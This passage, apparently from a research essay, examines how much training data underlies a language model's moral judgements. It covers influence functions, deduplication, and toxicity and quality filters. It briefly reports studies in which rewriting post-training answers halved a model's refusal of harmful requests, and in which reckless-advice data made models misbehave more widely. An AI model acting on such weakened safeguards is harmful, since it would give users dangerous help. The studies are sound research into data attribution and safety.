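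The search itself was then fairly simple. For a given test image, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, retrained a few networks and measured the margin. They did the same with 20, 40 and so on, estimated where the margin would reach zero, and added 20 per cent to be safe. They tried this on 300 randomly chosen test images. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer training images changed the answer, and for a fifth, fewer than 40 were enough. (Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as under 200 images, or 0.4 per cent of the training set. 250 images would be 0.5 per cent.)

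These numbers are upper bounds. For over 90 per cent of the 300 test images, retraining confirmed that the chosen set was large enough, but a better search might have found a smaller one. The choice of search makes a big difference. With the best rival way of ranking images, flipping a fifth of the test images took more than 600 removals each. So if a search finds no small set of documents behind a moral judgement, the judgement may be robust, or the search may have been poor.

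The sets were also specific to each test image. Removing 40 photographs might make a network misclassify one odd picture of a cat, but it would not stop the network recognising cats in general. Moral judgements could easily behave the same way. A model's judgement of one strange story might depend on a handful of documents, while its general disapproval of betrayal depended on millions. A study of a shared commitment therefore has to use many stories and test what removals would change the judgement on most of them.

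Ilyas and colleagues also tested contradiction, by giving training images wrong labels instead of removing them. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to change the answer. Each wrong label had about as much effect as six deletions, compared with exactly two for a rewritten document in the voting example. When images are deleted, similar ones can partly make up for the loss, but consistent wrong labels teach the network a particular wrong answer. An answer with large data support can therefore still be vulnerable to contradiction.

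Each network took only 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics chip, so training 300,000 of them took about 1,400 chip-hours. Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times, so *DsDm* (2024) applied datamodels to GPT-2-style language models using TRAK, a method that estimates the weights from the gradients of trained models.

### Influence functions and text

Influence functions, which come from statistics, also avoid most of the retraining. They start from a single trained model and estimate how its output would change if one training example counted for slightly less. Apart from a sign convention, the influence of document d on question q is

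I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the model's prediction loss, on the document or on the question with its answer. The gradient ∇L(d) describes how training on the document would shift the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how steeply the total training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Removing one document moves the model little where the loss rises steeply, because much of the other data would then fit worse. Multiplying by ∇L(q) converts the shift into a change in the answer.

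Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used this formula to look for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a classifier's decision. Their method estimates how much each text contributes to the decision, sorts the texts, and adds up their contributions until the total is enough to flip it. It then updates the model as if those texts were gone, re-estimates their contributions, and looks for a smaller set among them. The researchers then removed the set and retrained the classifier to check whether the decision flipped.

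The method found a flipping set for about 80 per cent of film reviews, where the classifier had to tell praise from criticism, but for only about 10 per cent of student essays, where it had to pick out the top grades. Hate speech, the task closest to a moral judgement, fell in between, at 53 to 67 per cent depending on how the researchers represented the text. The sets for film reviews averaged 151 or 303 texts, again depending on the representation.

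The classifier labelled one positive review as negative. The review praised a film for rising above its plot of sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing a single training example, a scathing review of another film that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed the label. The classifier had relied on the shared vocabulary. Removing a small set of examples would also have reversed some decisions that the classifier made with high confidence, so a confident verdict on betrayal would not show that many documents supported it.

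The failures with essays are harder to interpret. Only a tenth of the essays had top grades, so perhaps no small deletion could change the usual answer, or the approximation may have missed deletions that could. Yang and colleagues used only logistic regression, a simple classifier for which the formula works well. Broderick and colleagues had independently proposed a similar algorithm in 2020 to test whether the conclusions of economic studies would survive dropping a little of the data.

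### Redundant support is hard to trace

Several of the formula's assumptions fail for language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and H is so large that researchers have to approximate it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three such approximations on small language models, using grammatical patterns and facts whose sources they knew. The highest-scoring texts were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact being tested.

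Redundancy can also make a lesson's support look much smaller than it is. If a thousand articles all teach the same lesson, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence close to zero. Adding up the thousand influences would then suggest that the lesson has hardly any support. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) raises the same problem for near-copies, which can hide the effect of any one text.

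Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much harder redundancy makes the search. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one, and varied the number of differently worded documents per fact. TRAK found the right document about 90 per cent of the time when each fact had only one, but fewer than 10 per cent of the right documents when each fact had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, a popular approximation to the influence formula, fell from 70 to 45 per cent.

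Part of the trouble comes from the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. Its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. If a model already gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 after "betraying a friend is", a document containing "betraying a friend is wrong" produces almost no gradient at the last word. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p / (1 − p)), which removes the shrinking factor, and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of all its tokens. With these changes, several methods found nearly all the right documents on the first of their two tasks, even with 50 documents per fact.

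This is encouraging, but 50 documents is far fewer than the millions that might condemn betrayal. Keyword search also did very well in these tests because the invented facts had distinctive names. Disapproval of betrayal has no distinctive name to search for, and many of the texts that express it may never use the word "betrayal".

Direct measurement takes too much compute to replace these approximations. According to *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), testing a single example takes two training runs that are identical except for one row of one batch. In the paper's own test of this kind, the example's effect had decayed by the end of training. Measuring a million documents one at a time would require a million such runs and would still miss their combined effect.

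### Deletion and contradiction in language models

Toxic language is one of the few value-laden properties that researchers have tried to remove from a language model by deleting the training data behind it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Removing the 10 per cent of documents that most influenced toxicity reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

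The apparent high redundancy was partly a result of deleting whole documents. A document's score mixed the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and of isolated, unusual words in harmless text. When the researchers picked out about 2 per cent of the tokens and penalised the model for learning to predict them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. But a penalty is stronger than a deletion because it pushes the model away from predicting those tokens, so the two results do not show how much of the improvement came from better targeting.

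In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of deleting and contradicting the same post-training examples. They used influence functions to choose the examples that seemed to contribute most to teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests. The ordinary model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, a standard test of such refusals. Retraining without the chosen examples gave 0.83, and retraining without random ones gave 0.81, so the targeted deletion lowered the score no more than random deletion did. Rewriting the answers in the chosen examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.42, compared with 0.63 when random examples were rewritten. Their main experiments tested whether a model would admit that a question has no reliable answer. In these they changed only 2.5 per cent of the examples and found the same general pattern across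 four models.

In language models too, adding data that contradicts a judgement therefore seems to have a much stronger effect than deleting data that supports it. The size of the difference may not carry over to pretraining, where contrary documents would compete with far more text. But the result does suggest that a judgement could survive every realistic deletion and still be removed by another realistic change to the data, such as adding contrary documents.

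Two of the seven behaviours that Rosser and Lee studied in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) come closer to moral judgement: referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, and leaning towards politically liberal answers. They trained a base model on 25,000 example answers, removed the 10 or 25 per cent that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, and trained it again. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour hardly more than removing examples at random did. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples both used "valid" and mentioned feelings or concerns, yet removing 10 per cent of the examples did not stop the model from telling people that their feelings were valid.

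To check that their methods could work, they also mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which make a model misbehave more widely, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the 6,000 that another language model judged most suspicious reduced the misbehaviour from 19 per cent of answers to none, while random removal reduced it only to 14 per cent. Targeted removal therefore works when a distinct set of examples causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect that it failed in the other cases because the behaviours were already present in the base model and almost any example answers would bring them out. The liberal lean appeared even after training on coding problems alone. If they are right, the lean comes mostly from the data used in earlier training, which their experiment left unchanged.

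### Nobody has measured it for a moral judgement

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of data support for a large language model's moral judgement. The nearest work is *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which searched the public training data of OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model, for phrases matching the model's moral answers. For answers in English, 96.4 per cent of the matching documents came from pretraining, but only about 3.1 per cent of the words in the answers were copied from them. Right and wrong answers overlapped with the training text almost equally.

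The low overlap is good evidence that the model was not reciting memorised verdicts. The 96.4 per cent is less informative, since pretraining supplies nearly all the text in which a match could occur. The study also warns that a match does not establish that a document caused a judgement, and *DataDignity* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own rankings of source documents. To show causation, someone has to change the data and train again. (Adding noise to a finished model's activations is cheaper, but tests how firmly the network holds a distinction, not how much text taught it.)

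The missing experiment could follow the method of Sindlinger and colleagues. They split a corpus into text that contains a grammatical pattern and text that does not, train one model on the whole corpus and another only on the text without the pattern, and check whether the second model fails to learn it. This works only if a filter can isolate the pattern and models learn it from particular examples. If web text encodes shared morality redundantly, the second condition fails, because models would also learn that morality from text about other things.

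Language models can sometimes learn a grammatical construction without direct examples of it. In a study that Sindlinger and colleagues review, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. But in another study from the same review, models failed to generalise when invented words appeared only in indirect contexts. Nobody knows how often indirect evidence is enough for models to learn moral judgements.

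Something similar happens with facts. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models, edited the next stretch of their training data, and continued training for 150 to 500 steps. They replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score a model would get by always guessing the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was 17 to 44 per cent of the data. In a separate test, swapping "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions reduced the models' gender bias.

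This method takes little compute, but it measures only what the edited stretch of training adds. A model that learned to condemn betrayal in its first thousand steps would keep condemning it even if we removed all the relevant data from the next five hundred. To test a shared commitment, we would probably have to train a model from scratch on the filtered data.

### What the experiment would involve

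We could begin with a few hundred short stories in matched pairs, such as one in which a man sells his friend's secret and one in which he keeps it. The pairs would control for a model's tendency to answer "wrong" regardless of the story. Some stories would concern shared commitments and others contested judgements. For each story, we would record the model's margin between condemning and excusing the act.

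Next, we would score every document in the corpus for its contribution to those margins, preferably by several methods, and remove the top 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent in separate training runs. We would compare each run with one that removed an equal amount of random text, and with another that removed neutral text on the same topics, in case the model had merely learned less about friendship. We would replace whatever we removed with other text to keep the amount of training equal. The runs would therefore measure removal and replacement together, and Matlin and colleagues point out that an estimate for one kind of change does not justify conclusions about another. In a further set of runs, we would rewrite the chosen documents so that they approved of betrayal.

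If targeted removal changed the judgement no more than random removal did, the judgement could be robust, or our scoring could have missed the documents that support it. We could test the scoring by planting invented rules in the corpus, such as that whistling before noon is shameful, with 500 documents teaching one rule and 50,000 teaching another. A method that could not find the documents supporting these rules would be unlikely to find those supporting the judgement that betrayal is wrong.

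Four amounts of text, four treatments and three repeats, plus three runs on the full corpus, make 51 training runs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and an H100 chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would then take about 83 chip-hours, and the whole experiment about 4,250. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is less than $10,000, not counting one or two further passes over the corpus for each scoring method. With 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, the whole experiment would take about 6 million chip-hours and cost about $12 million. Fitting a datamodel from 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million even for the small model.

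A university group could run the small version, although a model of that size might judge the stories too unreliably to be of much use. The small version also wouldn't show what happens as the corpus grows towards the scale of the web. A better design would repeat the experiment at three or four corpus sizes. If the number of documents needed to flip a judgement rose in proportion to the corpus, the judgement would be harder to remove by accident from a larger corpus. If the number stayed at a few thousand, the judgement would depend on a smaller share of the text as the corpus grew, and a filter that discarded a tiny fraction of a large corpus might remove it.

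## How often text expresses moral judgements, and how much is repetition

The number of documents we would have to remove to flip a moral judgement depends partly on how many express it, and our intuitions about that number are unreliable. Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, asked 581 Americans how much of their daily conversation touched on morality. The average answer across four versions of the question was 21.5 per cent, about as much as people thought they talked about food.

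The researchers then compared these guesses with recordings. For other projects, 542 people had used a phone app that recorded short snippets of sound at intervals through the day, producing 50,961 transcripts. At least three trained students read each transcript and marked whether it had moral content. If it did, they chose among ten categories, a virtue and a vice (such as loyalty and betrayal) for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory, and a further category for general words such as "wrong" or "ought" that didn't reflect a more specific concern. Of the snippets, 4.7 per cent had moral content, with 3.9 per cent fitting one of the foundations and 0.8 per cent falling in the general category.

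For written text, Atari and colleagues trained a classifier on about 35,000 labelled tweets and then on 6,983 hand-labelled Facebook posts. The classifier detected moral language in 2.2 per cent of 111,886 private posts. Nearly half of that language concerned fairness and cheating, and another 31 per cent care and harm. Loyalty, authority and purity made up the remaining fifth or so, so loyalty and betrayal together probably appeared in fewer than one post in 200.

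The coders agreed well about the conversations (0.80 on a scale adjusted for the rarity of moral content) and less well about the Facebook posts (0.59). They also defined moral content broadly, counting "I love you" as care and "Ew. That looks disgusting" as degradation, although neither judges anyone's conduct.

All the participants lived in the United States, and none of the samples was representative. The recordings came from people in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and older adults in Tucson. Atari and colleagues suggest that people in societies with stricter norms might mention shared values more often, to show that they conform, and mention values their neighbours reject less often. The American figures are therefore weak evidence about other countries. They also cover only talk and private posts, which make up little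 of a training corpus.

### A small share of a very large corpus

If, as an illustration, 2.2 per cent of the tokens in a corpus had moral content, a trillion tokens would include 22 billion moral ones, roughly the length of 170,000 novels. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, which would include about 130 billion moral tokens. If moral content were a hundred times rarer in web text than on Facebook, the mix would still include more than a billion.

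The real figure could be quite different, because 2.2 per cent is a share of posts, and the posts averaged only 29 tokens. Documents in C4, a widely used cleaned extract of Common Crawl, average 486 tokens, about 17 times as long. If every stretch of 29 tokens had an independent 2.2 per cent chance of moral content, 31 per cent of C4's documents would contain some. In practice moral talk clusters, so fewer documents would contain any, and each of those would contain more. The share of text counted as moral therefore depends on whether we count short passages or whole documents.

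Young children hear far less language than language models are trained on. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about a million utterances by and to English-speaking children aged one to six. If an utterance averages five words, that is about five million words, or roughly a millionth of Olmo 3's training mix. The researchers searched for some 2,000 moral words and used human ratings to separate moral uses from irrelevant ones (a "fair" share from a science "fair"). Words for care, harm and fairness tended to appear earlier and more often than words for loyalty and betrayal.

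They then built a computer model with no prior moral knowledge and trained it on the morally relevant snippets. The model could predict people's moral judgements of situations that the conversations had not covered. If a few million words are enough to teach some elementary morality, a filter would have to remove almost all of those 22 billion tokens to prevent a model from learning it. However, the researchers had already picked out the relevant snippets, whereas a language model has to learn from them mixed in with everything else.

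### Judgements that nobody states

Counts of moral language mostly capture explicit judgements, but many moral judgements are implied. "I'm sorry I told them" implies that telling them was wrong. A law that punishes theft more severely when the thief is a trusted employee treats the breach of trust as an additional wrong. A one-star review of a builder who took the deposit and vanished may contain no moral words, and the same is true of a story in which a woman stops returning her friend's calls the day after the friend talks to a journalist. A model could still learn the relevant norm from each of these texts.

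Researchers have begun to label the values that text implies. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) links events in news stories to 54 values, based on what each person or organisation did. Being responsible, being just and being helpful were among the most frequent. This suggests that ordinary reporting of who did what contains a good deal of moral information. However, the labels cover values in general and do not show how many readers would condemn an act.

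Human coders can find little moral content even where one would expect a great deal. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) chose forums likely to contain moral talk and oversampled comments with moral vocabulary, but coders still labelled 10,220 of the 16,123 comments non-moral. On one forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong, coders found no moral sentiment in 456 of 1,339 comments, about a third. Some of those were presumably jokes or requests for details. Others may have taken a side without using language that fitted the coding scheme.

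Software makes counting easier but adds its own errors. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2024), Nguyen, Chen and colleagues compared three dictionaries of moral words and found that nearly 90 per cent of the words in the largest appeared in neither of the others. One dictionary assigned a 140-word post to the authority foundation because it contained the word "refuse" once. Language models can also miscount. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026), a model given a few labelled examples in its prompt overcounted mentions of values by 61 per cent, while a version of the same model trained on labelled data undercounted them by 54 per cent, so their totals differed by a factor of 3.5.

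This may help explain why, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of moral judgements in Common Crawl, C4, or the large open corpora Dolma and FineWeb. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion web pages by subject, based on a library classification, so one could count the pages about ethics. But a page about ethics may not express a moral judgement, and an advice column that does, such as one about a disloyal friend, would probably have some other label.

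The closest measurement concerns politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training corpora of three open models, including about 474,000 from Olmo 3's. They left out collections of code and mathematics and used two language models to classify the English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' stances.

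Political stances are contested judgements, so this result fits the view that a model's answers on contested questions follow the mix of opinion in its training text. It cannot show that the documents caused the answers, and the corpora leaned too similarly to offer much contrast. But the method would transfer easily to shared commitments. Someone could sample half a million documents and check whether each one condemns betrayal, approves of it, or implies either judgement.

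### How developers find copies

Counting such documents would still overstate the support for a judgement if many were copies. Fingerprints identify exact copies but miss copies in which even one date has changed.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found near copies with MinHash, using runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Computing this for every pair in a large corpus would take far too long, so the program uses a hash function to give each run an arbitrary number and keeps the smallest number from each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number is equal to their similarity.

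One such match proves little, so the program collects 9,000 numbers per document and arranges them in 450 groups of 20. It treats two documents as possible copies if they agree on all 20 numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This chance is about 1 in 2,300 for documents that share half their runs, 30 per cent for those that share 70 per cent, and over 99 per cent for those that share 80 per cent. The program then checks each possible pair by counting how many edits would turn one document into the other.

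Lee and colleagues also looked for repeated passages inside documents that otherwise differ. They joined the whole corpus into one string, took the text from each position to the end, and sorted these sequences alphabetically, so that those starting with the same passage were next to each other. They then removed repeats of 50 tokens or more. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared in C4 more than 61,000 times.

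Even after simpler deduplication, near copies made up 3 per cent of the documents in C4 and 14 per cent of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. In C4, much of the repeated text seemed to be computer-generated, such as adverts that differed only in place names. In RealNews, the same article often appeared on several sites. The adverts have little to do with morality, but a syndicated column about a scandal could repeat one writer's moral judgement hundreds of times.

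Developers of recent corpora start from rawer text and remove far more of it. The table shows how many billions of documents remained after each stage. *Olmo 3* filtered out poor pages before deduplication, while *Essential-Web v1.0* did most of its filtering afterwards.

| Stage | *Olmo 3* | *Essential-Web v1.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 | 248.4 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 | 91.7 |
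| After removing near copies | 9.8 | 70.5 |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 | not done |

Both lost around three-quarters of their documents, mostly as exact copies. Some of these exist only because the crawler visited the same site again.

Meaning-based deduplication also looks for documents that make the same point in different words. SemDeDup, a method from 2023, uses a neural network to turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups the embeddings into clusters, compares the items within each cluster, and keeps one from each set of close matches. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes its use on video, where it removed about 30 per cent of the training data.

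*CuraWeb* (2026) reports clusters of up to several hundred thousand web documents, even after a search for shared wording. In some clusters, nearly every document was redundant. Meaning-based deduplication usually discards a document whose similarity to another exceeds 0.95, where 1 means the same embedding. *CuraWeb* replaced this rule with a weighted vote because the fixed cut-off discarded too much useful technical text. Meaning-based deduplication might reduce a thousand web pages of sayings about false friends to a handful, but it would be unlikely to merge two novels about betrayal, because their characters, settings and events differ.

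### Six hundred pages from twenty originals

In the earlier voting example, 600 pages condemned betraying a friend and 500 approved of it. Suppose the 600 are 20 sermons, each posted 30 times, while a different person wrote each of the other 500. Deduplication would leave 20 votes against 500, flipping the verdict although nobody had tried to change it. If the developers kept the copies, the verdict would stay the same, but removing four sermons and all their copies would flip it, leaving 480 votes against 500. If both sides had the same number of copies per original, deduplication would not change which side had the majority.

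Whether copies should count depends on why they exist. A page that a crawler saved 30 times is still one person's opinion. If 30 parishes post the same sermon, that is some evidence that 30 people agree with it, although they did not reach that opinion independently. Deduplication removes the extra copies in both cases. The remaining originals may not be independent either, since 20 preachers may have trained at the same seminary. The number of originals is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of independent sources.

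Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that what counts as a copy also depends on how capable the model is. They translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German and measured how training on each version would change a model's parameters. In weaker models, the change depended mainly on surface features such as the language. As models became more capable, a page and its translation produced increasingly similar changes. A fable in 50 languages may therefore work like 50 different texts when training a weaker model, but more like one text repeated 50 times when training a more capable one.

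They summarise this in a formula for the effective number of independent documents:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them if all are equally common, and ρ is the share of the model's response that depends on meaning rather than wording. Suppose the 600 pages were translations and paraphrases of the 20 sermons. They would be equivalent to about 150 independent documents if ρ were 0.1, and about 19 if ρ were 1. Uneven copying lowers the number further. If one sermon accounted for 410 of the pages and the other 19 for ten each, the effective value of K would be about 2, and with ρ at 1 all 600 pages would be equivalent to about two independent documents. The repeated pages would still push the model in the same direction, but would add very little new information.

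Kazdan and colleagues also compared the embeddings of 192 million pages. In samples of more than about ten million, each page's closest neighbour was more similar to it than the trend from smaller samples predicted, so larger corpora seem to contain more and more restatements. If that holds for moral text, the number of independent sources behind a judgement would grow more slowly than the corpus.

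### What happens to a model without the copies

Removing copies generally helps, or at least does little harm. Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without its duplicates. The models trained without duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often, predicted new text at least as well, and needed fewer training steps. However, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that much smaller models, trained repeatedly on 100 million tokens, did worse on test text after extra deduplication. The test text came from ordinary C4, which may have favoured models that had seen the same repeated material.

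Kazdan and colleagues trained models on limited pools of documents, so many documents were repeated. The repetition hardly affected the smallest models but hurt larger ones progressively more. Their largest model had only 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is uncertain.

These experiments measured how well models predicted text and, in Lee and colleagues' case, how much they recited. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Kazdan and colleagues tested moral judgement. There is some indirect evidence that models can learn moral judgements without heavy repetition. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash to deduplicate training text. Models trained on deduplicated text can tell that betraying a friend is wrong, so they do not need thousands of verbatim copies to learn it. This evidence is weaker for assistants,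 because they may have learned the judgement in post-training.

A direct test would be to train two models on equal amounts of text, one from a corpus that includes duplicates and one from the same corpus with the duplicates removed, and give both the matched stories about kept and betrayed secrets. The two runs would cost about $330 at the size and prices assumed for the small removal experiment. If the models differed only in their contested judgements, that would suggest that copying amplifies some opinions but isn't needed for models to learn the morals people share.

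However, training can reintroduce repetition after a corpus has been deduplicated. *Olmo 3* removed duplicates from its web text, then scored the remaining pages for quality and deliberately repeated the best of them during training. A moral judgement on a high-scoring page can therefore still appear several times, but which judgements are repeated now depends on a quality classifier rather than on copying across the web.

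## What changes when training text is filtered or rewritten

Unlike deduplication, which removes copies regardless of their content, filtering removes text because of its content. Filters for obscenity, abuse and poor quality discard many pages on which people quarrel, accuse each other and apologise, even though developers don't set out to remove the idea that betraying a friend is wrong.

Researchers have tested filters by training models on the text that remains, usually to see whether the models become less toxic. Toxicity here means roughly insults, threats and obscenity, so these experiments bear on morality only indirectly, though recognising an insult takes some grasp of how people ought to treat each other.

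### How filters work and what they get wrong

The simplest filters use a list of forbidden words. C4, for example, excludes every page that contains any word from a list of obscenities. Such a filter ignores context, so it can discard a report of a rape trial along with pornography. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested a list based on Hatebase, a database of hate speech, and found that two of its five most frequent matches were "married to" and "of white", so a filter using that list would flag a sentence like "She was married to a dentist".

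Classifiers take some account of context. The widely used Perspective API learned from forum comments that people had labelled for profanity, insults and threats. It gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and developers remove everything above a threshold they choose. Its documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that a threshold of 0.9 removed 5 per cent of the text in C4, while a threshold of 0.3 removed 39 per cent. They also note that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects its annotators' own norms. Other classifiers reflect different norms. When Stranisci and Hardmeier compared two other classifiers, one flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that the other had flagged.

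Quality filters favour pages that resemble reference texts such as Wikipedia and books. In Longpre and colleagues' data, academic papers, biomedical papers and computer code scored low, so a strict filter would discard much useful technical writing. Books scored high but contained more profanity, abuse and sex than any other source. Quality filters therefore tend to keep novels, including their depictions of adultery and betrayal, while toxicity filters tend to remove them.

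Developers can also ask a language model to rate each page. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had several models rate pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). One model gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. The article had jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball that sends radiation at people. Another model gave a 3 to a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets, citing illegal activity. The researchers chose a better model, combined it with a small classifier, and used the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful pages but also removes more harmless ones.

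### Who disappears from the text

Outsiders can rarely check what a commercial filter has removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their harm filters vaguely or not at all. They therefore ran seven published filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. They used software to pick out people's names and look up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. The table shows what share of the mentions each filter would remove. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

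| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
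| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

C4's word list and two of the three toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed text about women roughly two to four times as often as text about men of the same origin. Part of the reason is that "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. Developers may well want to remove pornography, but they are left with less text about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and classifiers always remove women at higher rates than men, but the Hatebase list removed post-colonial men more often than Western women, and Perspective hardly distinguished between the groups.

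The quality filters removed far more text, but they were poor at removing harmful text. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69.3 per cent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the harmful share of the text rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 per cent of all sentences and at least 90 per cent of the flagged ones.

Most of the harm filters removed less than 1 per cent of mentions of people. Such a small loss seems unlikely to endanger a moral commitment that people express in novels, advice columns and football forums. It seems more likely to affect which people a model treats as protected by that commitment, because this may depend on how often, and in what contexts, people of each group appear. This is a guess, since the study counted only people well known enough to be in Wikidata and trained no models.

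### Models trained on filtered text

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on versions of C4 and of the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources. They varied the age of the text, its sources, and the filter one at a time.

Models trained on the text most heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic language but were the worst at recognising it. The models that recognised it best were trained with a reversed filter, which removed the 8 per cent of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

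Toxicity filters may have done some of their harm by leaving the models less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because quality filters removed text too, yet improved the models' recognition of toxicity by about 2 per cent. The quality filters also made the models produce more toxic language, as we would expect if such filters raise the harmful share of the text.

When Longpre and colleagues removed all the books from the Pile, about 7 per cent of the data, recognition of offensive language fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 points on four tests where the original model had scored between 84 and 91. This small decline is consistent with redundancy, but the researchers gave every model labelled examples of each task before testing it. A model that had learned little about offensive language in pretraining could have caught up by learning from those examples, so the small decline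 may make the remaining text seem more informative than it was.

### Why some toxic text can help

It seems odd that a model should need abuse in its training text in order to become less abusive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, offer an explanation based on how networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept i as

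E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If the direction for toxicity nearly coincided with the one for slang, suppressing toxicity would also suppress slang. In a tiny model with 12 patterns to store in four dimensions, rare patterns became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of them to the training data.

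Li and colleagues then trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, whose share ranged from zero to 25 per cent. The models exposed to 4chan were more toxic at first. On prompts about minorities, the model trained on C4 alone had an average toxicity score of 41 out of 100, and the model with 10 per cent 4chan had 50.

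The order reversed once the researchers tried to correct the models. Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. Weak steering reduced the C4 model's score to 36 and the 4chan model's to 16, and both still predicted ordinary text almost as well. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought the scores to 39 and 27, while training on good example answers alone made much less difference (39 and 38). The benefit of steering was greatest when about 10 per cent of the training text came from 4chan, and shrank above that share.

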